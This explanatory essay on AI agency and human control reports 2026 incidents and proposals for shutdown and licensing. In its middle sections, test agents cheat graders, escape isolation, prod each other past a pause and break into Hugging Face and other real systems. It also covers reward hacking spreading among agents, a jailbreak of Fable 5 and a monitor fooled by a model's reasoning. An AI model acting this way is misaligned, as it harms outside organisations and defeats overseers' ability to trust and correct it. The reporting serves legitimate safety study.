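The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

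Cheating makes the measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. The difficulty comes from autonomy itself, because a model that can choose its own methods can choose ones the testers prohibited.

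AI agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. METR's trend implies that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

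These results are compatible because a programming task in a test comes with a clear statement of what counts as finished, while much of an employee's work consists of finding that out. Agents have become very good at choosing means and sub-goals but are still poor at judging which goals are worth having. A long time horizon therefore shows how long people can leave a machine alone, but not that it could take over deciding what to do.

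### Models that entered real companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent had to find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

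OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the incident to agents that would not give up. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found the hidden answer by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

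Agents also gave one another work. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. No person had set the goals they passed around, which puts these agents at the top of the autonomy scale.

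OpenAI judged the behaviour misaligned and called it a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also blamed itself, because one of its teams had noticed some of this activity in late May and its monitors were not running on these tests. The monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

The headline of Fatimah's (2026) report for the German broadcaster DW, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, fits only part of what happened. Most of the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. But some had begun collecting access and information for the group, whether or not it helped with their own task.

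In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its own models. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open, and they got into systems belonging to real organisations.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional one. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the episode from earlier points. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database.

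In July Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now takes a harsher view, attributing the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

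People reason this way too, as when a driver who is late decides that a light may still have been amber. This reasoning in these models is some of the best evidence that they pursue goals in more than a figurative sense, because the goal affected how they interpreted what they saw.

### How cheating spreads among agents

OpenAI's agents influenced one another by accident, so it is hard to tell how much that influence mattered. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how much such influence matters. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were told not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

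In most of the experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' work. The results in the table come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

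Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. The share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share who cheated was 12% after three rounds.

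Nobody told the agents to copy a cheat, and their rules forbade it. In that sense the networks developed a pattern that nobody had set, much as American cities developed around the car. But people helped start it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one without a planted cheat, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, which Vaid traced largely to a single sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see it.

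The pattern was also easier to escape than a road network. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. But in a different experiment, where agents met the new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. Behavior also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Sharing a bad habit does not yet make a group of agents a group agent, and nothing in these networks combined what the members knew into a common plan.

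### Harari's claim and the usual reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. With every earlier invention, people made the decisions, such as where to drop a bomb.

One of Harari's examples is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company wanted people to spend more time on its site, and its algorithms spread posts that kept them there. Many of those posts stirred up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the army was about to drive out of the country. No manager had told the algorithms to favour hatred. Harari concludes that the algorithms made a decision of their own and should bear a small part of the responsibility.

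The usual reply is that an AI system's goals come from people and firms. Facebook chose to pursue its users' attention, and it did little for years after activists warned it about Myanmar. OpenAI set the test its agents were trying to pass, and Anthropic's models never abandoned the exercise they were assigned.

This reply is right about where the goals came from, but it doesn't show that the machines are tools. A lorry driver also gets the destination from an employer, but is still an agent who decides when to brake. If an agent is something that has goals and acts on them, then the models in the 2026 incidents qualify. Calling them agents does not excuse the companies, though Leo Marx might have feared it would, because an employer often has to pay for an accident its driver causes.

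A goal can also "come from" people who caused it without choosing it. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that helped produce the model behind the Hugging Face incident, and that the training then reinforced the cheating. The company caused that tendency but did not want it. Under the purpose test, human goals explain why the agents were attacking software at all, but not why they attacked Hugging Face. No one at OpenAI wanted that attack, and the company gained nothing from it.

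Harari's larger worry is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). This would not require machines with goals of their own. By the correction test it would be a serious loss, because people cannot correct a financial system they don't understand, even if every program in it follows its instructions.

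### The dispute of November 2026

Harari describes people losing control of decisions by accident, but some people in the AI industry think humanity should hand over certain decisions on purpose. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to AI far more intelligent than people. Supporters often argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, leaving those decisions to people would lead to more deaths.

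Executives at rival companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman wanted people to keep "the agency over the future". Mills also listed earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives are at stake in a decision. Amodei has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

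Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explains that Amodei distinguishes AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a particular task. He considers it "clearly desirable" in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software. Castro adds that Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, saying that an autocrat may decide faster but that this is no reason to give up self-determination. Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while building much the same products.

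Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear when a machine performs the same task for millions of people. The Dutch tax authority used a program to score claims for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and officials wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Scoring a claim is a task, but the state used the scores to help decide which families to investigate, and that is part of governing. Harsh rules and stubborn officials caused most of the harm. The parents needed somebody to explain the decision and reverse it, and for years nobody did.

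A society could also pass from one side of the distinction to the other without voting on it, by handing over one useful task after another. Anthropic shows how far this can go in a single company. By its own account, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Each piece of code is a single task, but together they help determine what the next Claude will be. Amodei seems to recognise the problem, because he makes an exception here and wants meaningful human supervision whenever AI helps build its successors.

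### Particular machines as a third candidate

If machines are agents, people and the technological system may no longer be the only possible makers of history. Particular machines could direct events, as Carlyle thought great men did.

So far the evidence fits the system-centred account better. The AI agents of 2026 mostly fill roles that people held before, as in Critch's story of automated companies. They write code, test software and check one another's work, under the same competition between firms. If a machine did not do this work, another would replace it. No AI system is known to have pursued a lasting aim of its own, so by the purpose test none explains the direction of events over more than a few weeks.

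The replacement test gives particular machines more weight. In Vaid's experiments, an accepted cheat corrupted nearly every agent that ran on one model and none that ran on another. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A company's choice of model can therefore greatly affect what happens.

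A model can also matter in a way that no individual person could, because a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. One careless programmer among a thousand does limited harm, and the others may notice, but a thousand copies of one model are likely to share the same weakness and may miss it when they check one another. In a small example that Anthropic found, one of its automated monitors accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake, and so would have missed the incident.

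For now, though, the differences between models come from the companies that train them. Anthropic thinks the newer models behave better because it changed their training, and after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI began training its models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. These machines are agents, but people can still revise their characters, as no one could revise Napoleon's. That would change if models came to train their successors with little supervision, because a habit could then pass from one model to the next without anyone at the company choosing it.

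## Can advanced AI still be switched off?

AI models run on computers that need electricity, so in principle people can always switch them off. In practice, the difficulty depends on how much AI they want to switch off. The table separates four cases. Frontier AI means the most capable models at any given time.

| To stop | People must switch off | Who can order it | Time needed | What else stops |
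|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running agent | One program, or its access to a model | Its user, or the company hosting the model | Seconds, once somebody notices | The agent's task |
| One hosted model | Every server that runs it | Its developer, or a government with power over the developer | Hours | Products built on it, unless another model can take over |
| All frontier AI | The data centres of several companies in at least two countries | No single authority | Perhaps hours for each company, but far longer to reach agreement | Most AI services and the work that relies on them |
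| Networks and power supply | Internet links or electricity grids | Governments and network operators together | Minutes for a grid, possibly never for the whole internet | Payments, communications, water pumps |

### Stopping one agent

An agent has two parts, which often run in different places. A model on a company's servers chooses the next step, and an ordinary program, perhaps on a customer's laptop, carries it out and reports the result. Stopping either part stops the agent. The customer can close the program, or the company can block the customer's account.

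Noticing the problem usually takes longer than stopping it. Knight Capital's faulty program traded for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days. Sometimes nobody could react in time. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, describes an agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. Switching off an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. The harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 published would have stayed on the systems that installed it even if Anthropic had stopped the model at once.

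### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a leading model to go offline for all its users. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government action had done this before.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations to help them defend their systems, and released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses of this skill. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified several weaknesses anyway and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the weakness. The government learned of their report.

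At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable or Mythos models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. It did this late that evening, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

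iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. He did not say what evidence had persuaded him. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had told the company about only one narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Kahn reports that some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon that winter over the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

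One department could act this quickly because it used a tool that requires little procedure. With an "is-informed letter", the Commerce Department can privately notify a single company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the use of export controls on models unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

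The order's legality is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether providing access to a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives the model's answers but never the model itself. Because Anthropic obeyed at once, the government did not have to win that argument in court before the models went offline.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

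Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

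The new classifier interrupted more harmless programming work, and some users found that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions. The suspension had also weakened allied countries' ability to defend their computer systems, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Andrew Bloster of the software security firm Black Duck says in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that security managers around the world have become wary of relying on models that can become unavailable overnight.

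The episode shows that a state can have a leading hosted model turned off within hours, even when its developer objects. This was easier because the developer, Anthropic, was an American company that chose to comply, and its customers used the models only through servers on which Anthropic could block their access.

It was also a mild test of what people lose when a model is switched off, because Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models stayed available throughout and most users could switch to something slightly worse. The availability of other models also limited what the government gained. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of an attack.

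Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not resist, so the case does not show how hard it would be to stop a model that did. The order also did not require Anthropic to stop every copy. Anthropic kept the models, and the order, as the company described it, did not prevent its American employees from running them internally. A developer that cuts off its customers may still be running the model itself, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a developer's own tests.

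### Why nobody can recall an open model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anthropic keeps the weights of its models on servers it controls. Some other developers publish theirs, so anyone can download them.

A published AI model is easy to copy. In November the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported running Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. Users often compress such models to about half a byte per weight, which would make this one about 13.5 gigabytes. Downloading that takes about 18 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The model then works without an internet connection, so its publisher can't detect the copy, stop it or add a new safeguard.

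In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew them about a day later because they had skipped a required test for offensive output. By then other people had downloaded the model, and some of them posted it again.

A government could still order websites to remove the file and forbid companies to use it, which would stop most large businesses. The biggest open models would be easier to control. At the same compression, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes. That fits on a cheap disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes a server with several expensive chips, and companies that rent out such servers are easier to find than laptops. These measures would reduce the number of people using a model, but hidden copies would remain. The developer of a closed model would face the same problem if someone stole its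 weights.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu thought the June order had worked badly as a safety measure, because officials had improvised with a trade law and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives.

The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, measured at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

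Covered companies would have to be able to suspend a particular account or pattern of use, cut off users, stop a model from producing output, and shut it down altogether. They would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

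The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after any of these incidents:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
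- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would preserve the weights and records, tell its users, and confirm that it had obeyed, which government inspectors would verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request to reconsider would not suspend the order.

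A company that broke the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company that just meets the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. For a company earning $50 billion a year from its system, the same fine would be only about a seventh of that daily revenue. The government could also ask a court to order such a company to comply.

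Lieu and Moran wrote that their bill addresses the problems behind both the June suspension and the attack on Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). As drafted, it would probably not have allowed an emergency order in either case. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face. In June the government knew of a jailbreak, but no model had killed anyone, caused great damage or pursued a goal of its own. The bill might not even have covered Fable 5, because the model was three days old and had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The department could fix some of this when it updates the bill's definitions, which it must do every year.

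The bill also has little effect on open models. It probably does not cover a company that only publishes weights and does not host the model for customers, and a shutdown order would not reach other people's copies.

The sponsors' general case is stronger than the drafting. Lieu points out that factories, subways and power grids have emergency switches, and that American regulators can order contaminated food off the shelves or recall seriously defective cars. No American law requires AI developers to be able to stop their models. Anthropic was able to do so in June, but customers and governments should not have to assume that every developer will always be able to. Agreeing on thresholds and appeals in advance would also make a shutdown order less arbitrary.

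Opponents argue that a built-in switch is itself dangerous. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, compares the switch to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 for telephones and modems. The chip gave the government a way to read messages, and within a year researchers found a flaw in it that others could exploit. The article says the comparison is imperfect, since the Clipper Chip threatened people's privacy, while a kill switch would threaten their access to a service. But if banks and power grids come to run on AI agents, anyone who gained control of the switch could disrupt them all at once. Foreign governments might also avoid American AI if Washington could turn it off.

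Much of this risk already exists. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide without any new mechanism, and an intruder with enough access to its systems could presumably have done the same. The bill would leave the controls with the company and give officials no direct access to them. It could still increase the danger if it led companies to replace several separate controls with one simple switch. The June order showed that foreign customers have good reason to worry whether or not the bill passes.

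The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 and somebody will have to introduce it again.

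### All frontier AI, and chips that need a licence

Lutnick could have sent the same letter to every American developer. Anthropic wrote that applying the June standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", and the companies could probably have complied within about a day. But older models and Chinese models would have stayed online. At least the United States and China would have to act together to stop all frontier AI, and each would want proof that the other had stopped. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power, but an inspector cannot tell from the outside what the computers are doing.

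Some researchers therefore want to build the control into the chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed ways to do this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). In one design, each AI chip has a tamper-resistant part that holds an identifying number and can check a digital signature. A licensing authority signs a licence that allows that chip to do a certain amount of computing. The chip tracks its use, and when the allowance runs out it stops, or slows down sharply, until it receives a new licence. Each licence works only once, and the owner can enter it by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

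With this design, chips stop unless the authority renews their licences, so nobody has to send a shutdown command. Suppose each licence allows 30 days of normal use and renewals are spread evenly through the month. If the authority stops renewing, half the chips will have stopped after 15 days and all of them after 30. With one-day licences, all the chips would stop by the next day, but a fault at the licensing office would then also shut down every data centre that depended on it.

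Much remains to be done before the plan could work. Companies already own millions of chips without this feature, and those chips will keep working for years. An owner with enough skill and money might disable the mechanism, and a country that makes its own chips could leave it out. The United States and China would also have to agree on who issues the licences. They could require signatures from both governments, but then either government could stop the other's AI by refusing to sign.

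The objection to a built-in switch is much stronger against licensed chips than against Lieu's bill. A developer that controls its own servers can already stop its model, whereas licensed chips would give that power to an outside authority. A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to anyone, and a criminal who knocked its office offline could threaten every licensed data centre. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, and cited the Clipper Chip. CyberScoop's article makes the same complaint about the Chip Security Act, another bill in Congress. As introduced in 2025, however, that bill only required certain exported chips to confirm their location, which is a much weaker requirement than a licence to run.

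### RAND on the internet and the power supply

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. If an AI spread beyond the data centres where its developers put it, governments might have to consider the networks and power supply that everyone uses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the worst possible incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible".

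In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three responses to the most extreme case, in which an AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer considers only measures that might work globally and that the United States could conceivably take quickly and alone.

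The most violent way to switch off advanced AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, each of which would produce an electromagnetic pulse. At its strongest, the pulse has a field of 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding, roughly like many data centres, would reduce the field tenfold, leaving about 50 volts across the same wire. Nobody can predict how many computers would survive.

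One explosion would produce a strong field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake this for an attack and might fire back. The pulses could also wreck electricity grids and cause the kind of worldwide blackout whose effect on harvests Moersdorf and colleagues modelled. An AI with shielded machines or backup copies might survive better than people would.

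Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it may not be possible. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it:

- The largest networks could stop telling other networks which addresses they can reach, so that data would have nowhere to go. The United States would need to control nearly all of these networks at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad.
- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root directory could shut it down. The directory is the starting point for turning names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies expired, but a capable AI could simply use the numbers.
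- Crews could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and cut the undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would carry on.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete it, without the internet to help them coordinate, while banks, factories and emergency services struggled to work.

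The last option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin", simple programs that copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that tracks it down and deletes it. These would do the least harm to everything else, and a hunter would have the advantage of running on whole data centres. But nobody has built one, and a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape human control, while strict limits might make it lose.

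Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer an effective answer. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, but suggests that these would often be better when the target is known. Finding the target may be the difficult part. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing the president's senior security advisers most needed to know who or what was behind the attack.

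Cutting the power to a whole region could be quick, as the accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal showed, but it would black out homes and might not stop the computers in large data centres. These centres usually have diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or more. Somebody would have to shut off the generators too, and a government could do that at a few known sites without blacking out anyone's home.

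The RAND paper assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no current system can do. Vermeer also expects much more from measures that countries plan together before a crisis. If the governments concerned had already agreed which data centres to disconnect and who would give the order, they could act locally within hours, and the United States would not have to choose alone between weapons and cables.

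## Does the power to switch machines off amount to control?

People who can stop a machine seem to be in charge of it, and if they cannot, the machine seems to be in charge of them. Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, made the second claim in 1863. He made it in a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, and signed it Cellarius.

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves as people choose which designs to keep. His example of a vestigial organ is the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, once a broad base that kept the hot pipe off the table. He expected machines to overtake people eventually, but thought each would still need the other. Because people would feed machines, repair them and build new ones, machines would treat them kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. He thought people would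 probably be better off domesticated than wild.

The letter, which is partly a joke, then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. Butler says that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a people who had destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a civil war that by their own account halved the population.

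### Turing, Wiener and Kaczynski

In a BBC talk in May 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not explain how people would recognise those moments. He thought that even if this worked, people should feel greatly humbled. In another talk from about the same time, he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

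A working off switch is little use to someone who lacks the information to use it in time. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands what it has done. He compared its operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because their nerves do not relay their body's position.

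One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Better information would have saved him, since he would have noticed the surplus if he had counted his stock every week. Knight Capital would have been harder to save, because its faulty trading program ran for only about 45 minutes.

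The most quoted version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, an American who killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reproduced a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which names Kaczynski only on the next page. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the passage to a much larger audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). One of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

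In the passage, Kaczynski describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without any deliberate handover or seizure of power. Eventually the machines are making decisions that keep society running and are too complex for people to make, and by then "turning them off would amount to suicide". He also considers a future in which people can still turn the machines off, but only a small elite has that control, and nobody needs the work of everyone else.

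Joy discussed the passage with friends, along with Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. The computer designer Danny Hillis answered the prediction by saying the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. People may also get used to leaving decisions to machines, but that is how Kaczynski expected them to drift into dependence.

### Does being unable to stop prove servitude?

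People cannot give up farming either. Eight billion people could not live by hunting and gathering, and roughly half depend on synthetic fertiliser. In *Sapiens* (2011), Harari argued that wheat had domesticated people, because growing it required them to clear stones and carry water for its benefit. But wheat has no goals, and people can still change what farms produce, even though they depend on farming.

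New Zealanders could not have stopped farming, but they changed their farms a great deal within a generation. Sheep farming, Butler's own trade, is an example. New Zealand had about 70 million sheep in 1982. The government ended nearly all farm subsidies from 1984, and farmers turned much of the land over to dairy cows and forestry. The country now has fewer than 25 million sheep.

People who cannot switch the machines off therefore depend on them. This dependence would amount to servitude only if people also could not redirect the system, or if it served someone else's aims at their expense. Kaczynski's claim that people will no longer understand the decisions is more worrying than his claim that switching the machines off would be suicide, because people who do not understand a system will struggle to redirect it.

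The first half of the argument also fails, because the power to stop a machine does not include the power to direct it. For example, a passenger can stop a train by pulling the emergency brake but cannot send it to a different town.

### What control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also require some action, so wanting the sun to rise does not give anyone control over the sunrise. Winning the lottery is not control either, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating.

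Under this definition, control depends on whether people can get what they want, not on whether they can command a particular machine. Someone can command a machine and still not get what they want, just as a farmer who cannot cook can go hungry after an excellent harvest. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if courts receive more AI-generated evidence than they can examine.

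Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control and illustrate them with a delivery company. The table's last column applies their list to an off switch.

| Requirement | In a delivery company | What an off switch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and changing them | Managers promise quick delivery, and revise the promise when a road closes | The option of ending the service |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Staff track the lorries, notice delays and choose new routes | One way to act, with no information about when to do it |
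| Enough variety for the problems that arise | The company has spare lorries and can send goods by rail | The same response to every problem |
| Subsystems whose goals fit together | Drivers earn a bonus for reaching a delivery target | Nothing directly, though the threat of using it may influence the drivers |

The power to switch a machine off is a small part of control. It helps only when people want something to stop, as Congress did when it cancelled Boeing's supersonic airliner.

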